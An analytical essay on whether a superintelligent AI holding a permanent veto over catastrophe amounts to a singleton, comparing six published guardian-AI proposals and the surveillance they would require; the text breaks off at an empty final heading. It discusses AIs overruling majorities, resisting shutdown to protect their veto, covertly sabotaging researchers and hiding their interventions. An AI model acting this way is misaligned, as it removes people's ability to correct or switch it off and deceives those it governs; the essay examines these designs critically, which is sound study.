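# Whether an AI with a permanent veto over catastrophe is a singleton

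## The question and the terms it uses

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a world government or a single very powerful AI. Some proposals for the period after such an AI arrives would give it only one lasting power, to stop catastrophes, and leave every other decision to people. Supporters and critics disagree about whether that power alone would make the world a singleton. If it would, anyone judging such a proposal would need to consider Bostrom's general arguments for and against singletons.

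### A vote that an AI blocks

Suppose humanity has survived the arrival of very capable AI and has agreed not to make choices that later generations could not undo until people have thought hard about what they want. A world assembly of a hundred members then votes 60 to 40 to let any group send self-copying probes to the stars and found whatever society it pleases wherever they land. Nobody can call back a probe travelling close to the speed of light, so the decision is final once the launches begin. An AI whose only job is to stop catastrophes, and which has stayed out of every earlier vote, judges the plan catastrophic and blocks it before any probes launch.

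The AI could have serious grounds for this. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) lists harms that a single rogue star system might impose on all the others. It could waste resources in a race for territory or create suffering on an astronomical scale. If physics permits, it could even trigger vacuum decay, destroying everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Forethought argues that even a tiny chance per star system makes such a disaster statistically certain somewhere among billions of galaxies. The sixty may know all this and still think the physics speculative and the freedom worth the risk. Stopping a terrorist from releasing a virus would reveal little about who is in charge, because almost everyone would approve. This case reveals more because the AI has overruled a lawful majority on a question where reasonable people differ.

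The AI in this story is a *guardian AI*, a superintelligent AI that holds a catastrophe veto and otherwise leaves people to govern themselves. A *catastrophe veto* is the power to stop only those acts or decisions that its holder judges to risk human extinction or a comparable irreversible loss. The veto in the story is also permanent. If the assembly votes again next year and the plan passes by 95 to 5, the probes still stay on the ground unless the AI has changed its judgment.

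### Superintelligence, reflection, lock-in and advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in almost every field that matters. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the common abbreviation ASI and a slightly stricter definition, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under either definition, the sixty may be unable to check the reasoning that defeated them. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of government tacitly assume that governors and governed have roughly equal cognitive abilities. Rost adds that nobody has had to examine this assumption because it has always held.

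The pause during which the assembly meets is a *long reflection*, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the task as figuring out what is morally good for the universe. The idea only works if nobody causes a catastrophe in the meantime, so *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* puts security first. It proposes a *night-watchman ASI*, a superintelligence whose only job is to keep world peace, to set the stage for something like a long reflection. The name comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The proposal aims to prevent extinction-level disasters without forfeiting much of the value of the long-term future, for instance by making bad values or a bad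 system of government permanent. A guardian AI can serve the first aim, but it puts the second at risk if its own permanence settles too many other questions.

The usual word for that worry is *lock-in*. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another, very close to the assembly's plan, is many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible. So the guardian AI has prevented a lock-in, but it may also be one itself. Forethought's nightwatchman essay, which proposes putting an enforcing ASI aboard every probe, calls its own scheme a lock-in event and defends it as perhaps close to the smallest amount of lock-in that avoids catastrophe.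 *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes its scheme in the hope of avoiding major lock-in altogether, on the ground that an AI with so limited a role would not decide how to divide up the universe.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other power large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, points out that what counts as such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. Dominating the world can also take much more than the power to destroy. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and could have razed cities with them, but ruling the world would have required more, perhaps including safety from every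 later attack. An agent could also have a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it to take over the world, roughly as a guardian AI that keeps to its job would.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. He published the 2005 note in a philosophy journal the following year. A singleton, Bostrom writes, is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", and he names two powers that this agency would have among others:

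1. It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether the threat came from inside or outside.
2. It could effectively control the major features of its domain, taxation and the allocation of territory among them.

Both are abilities. An agency that could set everyone's taxes but never does still has that ability, at least on the plainest reading. This matters for a guardian AI, which would be designed to leave taxes alone.

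Whether something is a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of the whole Earth would not count as one while independent space colonies were close enough to interact with it. If the sixty had carried out the blocked plan, the probes would have founded such colonies, and any singleton on Earth would have ceased to be one. By keeping the probes on the ground, the guardian AI prevents both a possible disaster and the rise of powers outside its control, so the outcome alone does not show which of the two it cared about.

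Bostrom counts many arrangements as singletons, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. He also includes a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided it coordinates the world's behaviour closely enough. A singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives may decide what it does. So a lively assembly does not show that the world in the example lacks a singleton. That depends on whether the assembly, the AI, or the two together make up the highest level of decision-making.

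Later definitions differ in emphasis. *Superintelligence* shortens the definition to a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making, and does not list that agency's powers. The answer then depends on whether an assembly is still "effective" when an AI can cancel its gravest decisions. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) refers to one coordinated agency and equates a singleton with a regime that solves the major global problems of coordination and bargaining. A guardian AI looks less like a singleton by that test, because it would solve the problem of catastrophes but leave governments to negotiate over trade and borders as before.

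Other writers have departed further from Bostrom's definition. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton*, by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, includes both of the 2005 powers in its definition but doesn't mention taxes and territory. Pablo, who created the EA Forum's entry on the subject, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, and a world that agrees on nothing except avoiding extinction might well not meet that requirement. The AI Safety Book's textbook page *What is an AI singleton?* applies the phrase to the AI rather than to the world order, and means an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. This usage is convenient but easily misleads, because a guardian AI is a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if it has become the one agency at the top of the world order. His 2005 version is the most useful for judging a proposal because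 it lists powers that a reader can look for.

### What a singleton would be good and bad for

Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so a supporter of a guardian AI can call it a singleton without conceding that the plan is bad.

Bostrom's main argument in favour of a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. In an arms race, every state arms because the others do, and all of them bear the expense even if no war follows. Bostrom gives three further examples: a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared, a single state or group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm the rest of humanity, and evolutionary pressure that slowly pushes a population towards a dreadful way of life. A world with many independent powers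 at the top may be unable to prevent any of these.

The case for a guardian AI is strongest where attack is cheap and defence is expensive. In a 2017 article, Bostrom imagines an inexpensive engineered microbe that could devastate the natural environment, with no affordable protection against it. The more independent actors have access to the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the microbe, by accident or on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. With ten actors, the chance of a year without a release is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 37 per cent.

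The main danger follows from the same concentration of power. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas other states remain when a single state fails in this way. Today, if a country ruins its economy, it may fall behind its competitors, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may intervene, and better-run societies may offer its reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no outside societies to correct it, although a good one might deliberately keep up a variety of societies within itself as insurance. Bostrom also thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might last for ever, which makes the danger worse. Smaller drawbacks include extra layers of bureaucracy and the risk of war if one group tries to set up a singleton by force. He nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that life originating on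 Earth will eventually form one.

How much of this applies to a guardian AI depends on which powers it really has. An AI that can only prevent extinction might bring most of the benefit in the microbe case and little of the danger. If it could also do anything else it liked, the world would rely on its restraint.

### Two views of a narrow veto

Those who think the veto can stay narrow can accept that the guardian AI is a singleton. Bostrom describes a singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life, one that only enforces a few background conditions. Alex_Altair and colleagues say that a singleton need not micromanage its domain and could allow many forms of organisation within strict limits. The proposed night-watchman ASI would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national police. Forethought's nightwatchman would act only against harms on the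 scale of galaxies and let the people of each star system govern themselves. On this view, the assembly in the example has lost only one vote and has kept the chance to go on deliberating, which the launches might have ended for everyone.

Their opponents argue that an AI needs the powers of a world ruler to enforce even one prohibition on everyone for ever, whatever use it makes of those powers. It must notice every serious attempt to break the prohibition, be able to defeat whoever makes the attempt, including the strongest state on Earth and any rival AI, and survive every effort to switch it off. Part of this argument comes from Bostrom's own work. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* summarises his view that the spread of catastrophic technologies could justify considering real-time surveillance of the whole world. Another part comes from republican political theory. Rost draws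 on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even someone kind who never does. By that standard, the assembly already had a master during all the years when the AI let its votes stand, though nobody noticed until the AI blocked the plan.

### What a verdict on a proposal needs

Much of this disagreement is about what it takes to enforce a veto, which depends on the veto's design. To assess a particular proposal, a reader first needs to know what the veto forbids, how the AI exercises it, and when, if ever, it ends. An AI that only declines to help build the probes needs far less power than one that disables other people's launch sites. The reader then needs to know what the AI must be able to detect, because it cannot stop a launch it does not know about, and finally how much force it must be able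 to use against people who ignore the veto.

The veto can be compared with Bostrom's two powers only once it has been defined precisely. That comparison describes the AI at a single moment, but a permanent power could grow over time, so we also need to ask whether the veto would stay within its limits. The veto could also be shared among several holders, or people could be given a way to end it. If an assembly could really take the veto back, even by a very large majority and after a long delay, it would be hard to call the AI supreme.

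## Describing the veto: what it forbids, how it works and when it ends

The story of the assembly does not say how the AI blocked the probes. It might have declined to build them, withheld a signature that the law required, or disabled the rockets on the pad. Published proposals are often hazy about this too. Before asking whether one of them creates a singleton, it helps to write down four things:

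1. what the veto forbids, and who decides whether an act falls under it;
2. whose acts it covers;
3. by what means the AI exercises it;
4. how it can end.

A veto can forbid an act, such as building a second superintelligence, or an outcome, such as a risk of human extinction. People can at least inspect a machine and argue over whether it counts as a superintelligence, but judging whether something risks extinction requires a forecast. In the example, the forecast concerned vacuum decay and rogue star systems, and the sixty could not check it. Even a short rule against an outcome gives a good deal of discretion to whoever makes the forecasts.

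Rules that forbid certain acts have borderline cases. A reader commenting on Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) raises the case of an AI that must stop invasions when the Chinese government sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Neyman expects such disputes and suggests that a panel of people could settle them, as courts do, or that the AI could simulate a panel and do what its members would have agreed on. These options are very different because only a real panel can tell the AI that it is wrong.

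To prevent catastrophes reliably, the veto has to cover everyone able to cause one, including other AIs and governments that never agreed to it. A veto over only the assembly's decisions would not stop a private company from launching probes without asking the assembly. A veto might expire on a fixed date, be ended by a vote, pass to a successor or, like the one in the example, be permanent.

### Refusal, withheld consent and interdiction

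How the veto works matters most. Two proposals could forbid the same people from doing the same things for the same length of time, yet one might put the AI in the position of an indispensable engineer while the other might require an AI that could overpower a country.

*Refusal* is a veto that the AI exercises by declining to do something nobody can do without it, so it needs no weapons. If only the AI can design and build an engine that approaches the speed of light, the sixty may pass their plan every year, but they can't carry it out unless the AI builds the engine.

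Refusing to do something is weaker than vetoing it, because someone else may do it instead. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study for the Singularity Institute, imagines AIs that refuse work on moral grounds, such as targeting banner advertisements for cigarettes. One of them tells its employer to "go buy a tool-level AI" instead. Presumably the employer does, and the advertisements run. The AI has avoided work it considers wrong but has not prevented that work from being done.

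Refusal therefore works as a veto only while the AI has no substitute, and people whose plans it has refused have a reason to build one. A guardian AI that relied on refusal could accept that its veto would end when they succeeded. To make the veto permanent, it would have to stop them from building a substitute, which goes beyond refusal.

*Withheld consent* is a veto in which the AI refuses to approve an action that requires its approval, and others enforce the refusal. Suppose the assembly's charter requires the AI's signature before any probe may leave, and human inspectors guard the launch sites. If the AI does not sign, the inspectors stop the launch. A permanent member of the UN Security Council has a power of this kind. It can block a resolution, but its vote does not physically stop a state that acts without one.

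This arrangement's main attraction is that it leaves the force in human hands, but that also leaves the outcome to humans. If the inspectors side with the sixty, or the assembly rewrites its charter, the missing signature stops nobody. For the veto to be permanent, every later generation of inspectors would have to enforce it, even against majorities they agreed with. A designer might add a rule that the AI steps in when the inspectors fail, but an AI that can do that has everything it needs for the third means.

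*Interdiction* is a veto that the AI exercises by physically or digitally stopping others from acting. The AI has to use it once people have their own machines. If a dozen countries can build the probes, the AI must detect and prevent each launch, even if it meets resistance.

The three kinds of veto differ in what happens if someone switches the AI off on the morning of the launch. Under refusal, the probes stay on the ground because nobody else can build the engines. Under withheld consent, the inspectors still turn the crews away because the signature is missing. Under interdiction, the probes leave. Only under interdiction does the prohibition depend on the AI's own continued strength, which gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off.

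An AI that can only persuade governments has no veto, because a government can hear it out and invade anyway. Neyman describes a fallback like this, in which countries will not give the AI the resources to stop an army, and it tries to prevent wars by diplomacy. The AI might still do a great deal of good as an adviser.

### Proposals that only forbid

The Gatekeeper is the narrowest of the well-known designs. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes it as a superintelligent AI with one simple goal, to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. It would watch for attempts with the least intrusive surveillance possible and stop them in the least disruptive way. It might start by spreading ideas that celebrate human self-determination. If researchers carried on regardless, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology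 to erase the memory of their progress from their computers and brains. An AI with a very narrow purpose can therefore still alter people's minds without their knowledge, even when it tries to cause as little disruption as possible.

The Gatekeeper blocks only rival superintelligences. Tegmark points out that it would not try to stop people from causing great suffering or even from going extinct. If a laboratory released the engineered microbe from Bostrom's example, the Gatekeeper would do nothing, so it does not hold a veto over catastrophe. It would also allow the assembly's probes, unless they carried a rival superintelligence or the settlers might build one.

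Tegmark notes that if spreading through the cosmos requires a superintelligence's help, humanity might remain trapped in the Solar System, because the Gatekeeper lets nobody build one. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary of the book's scenarios written for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) describes a world full of helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, with technological progress "forever stymied".

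Another reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* says they came up with a similar machine, a Guardian AI inspired by Charles Stross's novels, that intervenes only to prevent other powerful self-improving AIs. The reader then considers having it also prevent self-replicating weapons, meaning engineered germs and perhaps, one day, nanomachines. They argue that this addition is probably necessary to prevent extinction and probably feasible, whereas general peacekeeping is much harder. A ban on only rival AIs and self-replicating weapons is closer to a pure catastrophe veto than any of the fuller proposals.

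Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated manuscript, covers similar ground with a weaker machine. Turchin argues that a superintelligent guardian would bring back the very problem of control that it exists to solve. The manuscript therefore gives the job to narrow AI, which can be superhuman at particular tasks, such as sifting surveillance data, but lacks general intelligence. The plan has four steps:

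1. A state gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI, and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control nuclear weapons, biological risks and unauthorised AI research.
4. It bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

The AI Police would put monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of dangerous AI work to look for early signs of trouble. Turchin compares the system to today's intelligence agencies, but without their blind spots. He calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and says explicitly that he is not recommending it, only describing what a hypothetical "rational" agent would logically do.

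In this plan a government holds the veto. Turchin thinks the most likely places for such a project are the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government. The AI finds suspects and predicts their actions, but its owners decide what to forbid. If the result were a singleton, the government would be the agency at the top, and the AI would be one of its tools.

The division of labour could shift as the machine improved. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguish four levels of AI Nanny. The first is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large data-driven system built by an international project, or possibly a human mind running on fast computers as an "AI king". The third is a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and the fourth is a true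 superintelligence, which would be as hard to control as any other. Either a machine or a person could therefore make the final judgment in a system called an "AI Nanny".

### The night watchman's duties

Neyman imagines the night-watchman ASI as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts a race to superintelligence. The post spells out the AI's peacekeeping role in a list of duties:

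- It stops countries from invading one another, perhaps with exceptions that a major power insists on. Neyman would regret an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan but thinks one might be necessary.
- It prevents large-scale catastrophes, such as a genocide or a bioterrorist's release of a virus.
- It prevents competing ASIs, either by stopping the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the new systems to make sure they will not do anything it would want to prevent.
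- It protects its own integrity by preventing attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed in advance.
- It stops premature claims to space.
- It prevents other kinds of early lock-in, such as an entrenched authoritarian regime that uses AI to enforce its rule.
- It prevents underhanded negotiating tactics, extortion among them.

The AI gives a warning before it blocks a forbidden action. In the post's example, the AI sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells the Russian government that the invasion will fail because the AI is far more powerful. Neyman expects a rational government to back down. If the government does not, the AI destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

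The night watchman can be strict or permissive towards rival AIs. Turchin and colleagues cite the researcher Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents others from creating AIs and may start pre-emptive wars to stop them, and a reactive AI, which only limits the danger from them. A night watchman that stops training runs is proactive in this sense, even if it starts no wars, while one that audits the results is closer to reactive. Neyman also wants it to keep improving itself, so that it can safely allow others to build more capable systems. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy.

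The duty about space applies to the assembly. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had given the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside the Earth. He argues that we would reject that treaty today because its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. By the same reasoning, if Singapore tried to claim a large part of the reachable universe now and sent probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop them. It could block the sixty on these grounds even if physicists proved vacuum decay impossible, because the objection would be that the present generation has no legitimate right to decide the matter yet, which doesn't depend on a forecast of disaster.

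One commenter considers this duty unnecessary, since other countries would have ignored an English claim to the Milky Way by now, much as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly discovered lands. This objection is fair if the claim exists only on paper, but it is weak once probes have been launched, because later generations cannot call them back.

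The duty about negotiation has even less to do with preventing extinction. Neyman's example of an underhanded tactic is an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. The same commenter objects that most bargaining involves using leverage over the other side, so a ban on such tactics would be both vague and unwelcome to governments. To enforce it, the AI would have to judge whether ordinary diplomacy was fair. Almost all of the night watchman's duties are prohibitions, but they forbid much more than catastrophe.

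### Proposals that add positive tasks

Other designs give the AI things to achieve as well as things to prevent. The oldest of those discussed here is Yudkowsky's "Sysop", short for system operator, a superintelligent AI that would serve as the operating system for all matter in the Solar System and later in all of human space. Yudkowsky calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled, but someone who tried to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error, like the one a computer gives when a program oversteps its permissions. Yudkowsky admits that the picture is childishly human, and uses it to argue that an all-powerful AI need not be meddlesome.

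His reasons resemble Forethought's worry about rogue star systems. If many independent AIs arise one after another, most may be good, but one will eventually conquer everyone who lacks impregnable defences. A cruel ruler behind such defences could also create and torture trillions of conscious beings while nobody outside could help them. A single operating system would prevent both outcomes.

To do so, however, the Sysop has to forbid far more than extinction. It would refuse requests to kill someone, to take more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, or to upload a person into a computer against their will. It would also keep a presence on Earth, unobtrusive if possible, partly to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. Within these limits it would do whatever the inhabitants asked, up to making them superintelligent. It would also go well beyond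 a veto by distributing resources. Yudkowsky imagines it offering everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System for each person who uploads.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, is more modest about intelligence and less modest about equipment. His AI Nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have links to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would also control a massive contingent of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars, and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Its purpose is to keep the planet under control while humanity works out what kind of superintelligence it wants. The goals that Goertzel would program into it include:

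- a strong inhibition against altering those goals;
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly;
- a duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help put an end to disease, unwanted death and shortages of ordinary goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a duty to stop people from developing technologies that could keep it from meeting its other goals;
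- a strong inhibition against doing anything whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

The duty concerning technologies is the only item on this list that directly restricts what people may do, and it protects all the Nanny's other goals. Positive goals such as ending scarcity therefore widen the prohibition. Read literally, it would let the Nanny suppress an invention that endangers nobody but would disrupt its supply of housing.

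In another respect the Nanny is more restrained than the guardian AI in the example, because it has a strong inhibition against blocking a plan when a strong majority would oppose the block. If the assembly votes 60 to 40 for the probes, it is debatable whether such a majority exists. If the vote is 95 to 5 and the assembly reflects public opinion, there is little doubt that it does, and the Nanny would be strongly inhibited from keeping the probes on the ground. The guardian AI would keep them there anyway. The Nanny would still be very powerful, since Goertzel's wording for the handover presupposes that it controls the world. When critics told him that setting it up would require a world government, he replied that it would, "sort of": either one party would install it without asking the rest, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today.

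Tegmark writes that his Protector God resembles the Nanny, except that it hides. It is practically all-knowing and all-powerful, and it tries to make people as happy as possible while preserving their feeling that they run their own lives. Many of them doubt that it exists. It might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they slept.

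Under such an AI, the sixty might win their vote and then see one launch after another fail for no apparent reason. They could not appeal against the veto because they would not know about it. To stay hidden, the AI also lets the people it protects suffer some preventable harm, as British codebreakers in the Second World War acted on only some of the submarine attacks they knew about. It may even hold back human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape notice.

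### The six proposals compared

| Proposal | What it forbids | Whose acts it covers | Means | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Killing, coercion, abuse of conscious beings, taking more than one's share of resources | Everyone in the Solar System, later in all of human space | Interdiction, plus refusal of forbidden requests | No set date; depends on the AI's view of the consequences |
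| AI Nanny (Goertzel, 2011) | Technologies that threaten its goals | Everyone on Earth | Interdiction, through surveillance links and robots | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Gatekeeper (Tegmark, 2017) | Creating another superintelligence | Anyone who tries | Persuasion first, then interdiction by sabotage | No set date |
| Protector God (Tegmark, 2017) | Whatever it judges harmful enough to human happiness | Everyone | Hidden interdiction | No set date |
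| Narrow AI Nanny (Turchin, undated) | Unauthorised advanced AI research and other sources of global catastrophe | Researchers, companies and states everywhere | Interdiction by a dominant state, with AI surveillance | No set date; AI research may advance slowly |
| Night-watchman ASI (*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, 2025) | Invasion, mass-casualty attacks, unsafe rival ASIs, tampering with itself, early space claims, other lock-in, underhanded negotiation | States, groups and AI developers, but not ordinary criminals | Warning, then interdiction | Amendment or retirement by consensus of the major powers |

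All six rely on interdiction, for the reason Yudkowsky's cigarette advertiser illustrates. Their designers expect other people to have dangerous machines or be able to build them, so an AI that merely declined to take part would protect nobody.

None of the six is quite a guardian AI, though. The Gatekeeper doesn't prevent most kinds of extinction, and Turchin's system leaves the judgment to a government. The other four also forbid or do things that have little to do with catastrophe. A critic who shows that the Sysop or the AI Nanny would rule the world therefore hasn't shown that an AI with only a catastrophe veto would, because the extra tasks might be what gives those systems their power. To show that a guardian AI would rule the world, the critic has to start from interdiction alone and work out what an AI would need in order to stop every catastrophe that people have the means to cause.

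## What the AI must be able to see

Some forbidden acts are much harder to notice in advance than others. A government that means to invade its neighbour has to move tanks to the border, where satellites can photograph them. Someone breeding a deadly virus may need only a back room. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman allows the AI only "minimally intrusive surveillance", calls invasions easy to spot, and guesses that bioterrorism is a little trickier but not that hard. Neyman gives no argument for this guess, and the best-known argument about surveillance and catastrophe reaches a much less reassuring conclusion.

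### From easy bombs to preventive policing

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and balls in various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

His main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. If they had found instead that a battery, a piece of glass and some metal were enough, students would soon have worked out the method. No government could have collected all the glass, and people would have destroyed one city after another,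 some of them out of curiosity.

The argument from this story to surveillance has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may one day give individuals or small groups an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.
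3. Punishment does not deter them, even if the police are certain to catch them afterwards.
4. Secrecy fails sooner or later because other people rediscover the method, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already everywhere.
5. The only general protection left is to stop people while they are still preparing, which means watching everyone closely enough to notice. Bostrom calls this preventive policing.

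If even one country refused to watch its citizens, plotters from everywhere else could work there. The argument therefore also requires an authority that can make every state take part.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it doesn't. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis: technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing as weak as it is now. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one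 hot enough spark might set the whole desert alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example is useful without them. The inhabitants would find the danger absurd until they understood the chemistry. A guardian AI there would have to understand it before anyone else did, or it wouldn't know to watch for sparks.

The argument needs changes before it applies to a guardian AI. Bostrom counts as devastation any event that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, or that cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Both fall far short of extinction, so some of the weapons that worry him would lie outside a catastrophe veto. His reasoning also supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority condemns, such as releasing a plague. An AI that blocks the assembly's plan to launch its probes, which won by 60 votes to 40, needs some other justification.

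### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Encrypting messages would not help a plotter, because the cameras would record the screen and keyboard.

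Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With about 8.3 billion people and a world economy of about $120 trillion a year, the total would still be just under that, at roughly $1.16 trillion, or 0.97 per cent. Nobody has shown that such a system could run at that price. Bostrom thinks that if it did, it might even pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. A guardian AI could presumably run it for less, since it would not need the officers.

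Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance, and that it counts for more the likelier a black ball is. He offers no judgment on whether surveillance would be good overall, and he says he will discuss almost none of the downsides because they are already well known. He does mention that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide.

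Bostrom argues that a worldwide monitoring system would have to exist before it is needed, perhaps on standby, because nobody could build one in a few days. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could kill millions with it. Bostrom concedes that even an idle system makes oppression more likely, which bears on whether the veto stays within its limits.

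### What permanence adds

A society might hope to need the Panopticon for only a few dangerous decades, but a permanent veto has to work in every later century too. Over that much time, even a small miss rate *m*, the share of forbidden attempts that the veto-holder fails to stop, becomes serious. If people make *n* serious attempts a year, each with the same chance *m* of getting through, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *t* years is (1 − *m*)^(*nt*).

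Suppose there is one serious attempt a year and the AI stops 99 per cent of them. The calculation is the same as for the hundred actors with the engineered microbe, so the chance of a century without a catastrophe is again about 37 per cent. The AI would probably let an attempt through within a human lifetime or so. To be 99 per cent sure of safety for 1,000 years, it could miss only about 1 in 100,000 attempts.

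There may be far more than one attempt a year. If each of the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual made one attempt a year with a weapon that could kill everyone, the AI could miss only about 1 in 800 million attempts and still meet the same standard of safety.

The number of such people can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of them. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance felt oppressive enough to double the number of attempts, the AI would have to halve its miss rate to keep the risk the same. A novel is not much evidence of how large this effect would be, but an increase in attempts is plausible, and it would weaken the case for more monitoring.

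The AI will also suspect innocent people. Suppose it raises one false alarm per million person-days, or about one per person every 2,700 years. Among 8 billion people, that is still 8,000 false alarms a day and almost 3 million a year. If there is one real plotter a year, the AI would investigate nearly 3 million innocent people to find that plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, but this ratio is nearly 30,000 times higher. The investigations would therefore have to be very mild, perhaps no more than a second look by the AI.

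To miss fewer plots, the AI has to react to fainter signs, but it will then mistake more innocent people for plotters, because many more innocent people show faint signs than strong ones. A more intelligent AI would make fewer errors of both kinds, but it can't find evidence that doesn't exist yet. Someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an epidemic may order the same supplies and do the same work for months.

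The calculation is too pessimistic if the AI has several chances to stop each plot. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred attempts would all fail only once in a million. But three safeguards that rely on one AI's judgment would not be independent, because one mistake could make them all fail. The calculation also assumes that the danger lasts forever. Bostrom points out that a period of vulnerability can end when somebody invents an affordable protection. Most replies to the Panopticon try to use one of these two points, by adding safeguards that don't involve watching everyone or by making the attacks less dangerous.

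### Watching materials instead of people

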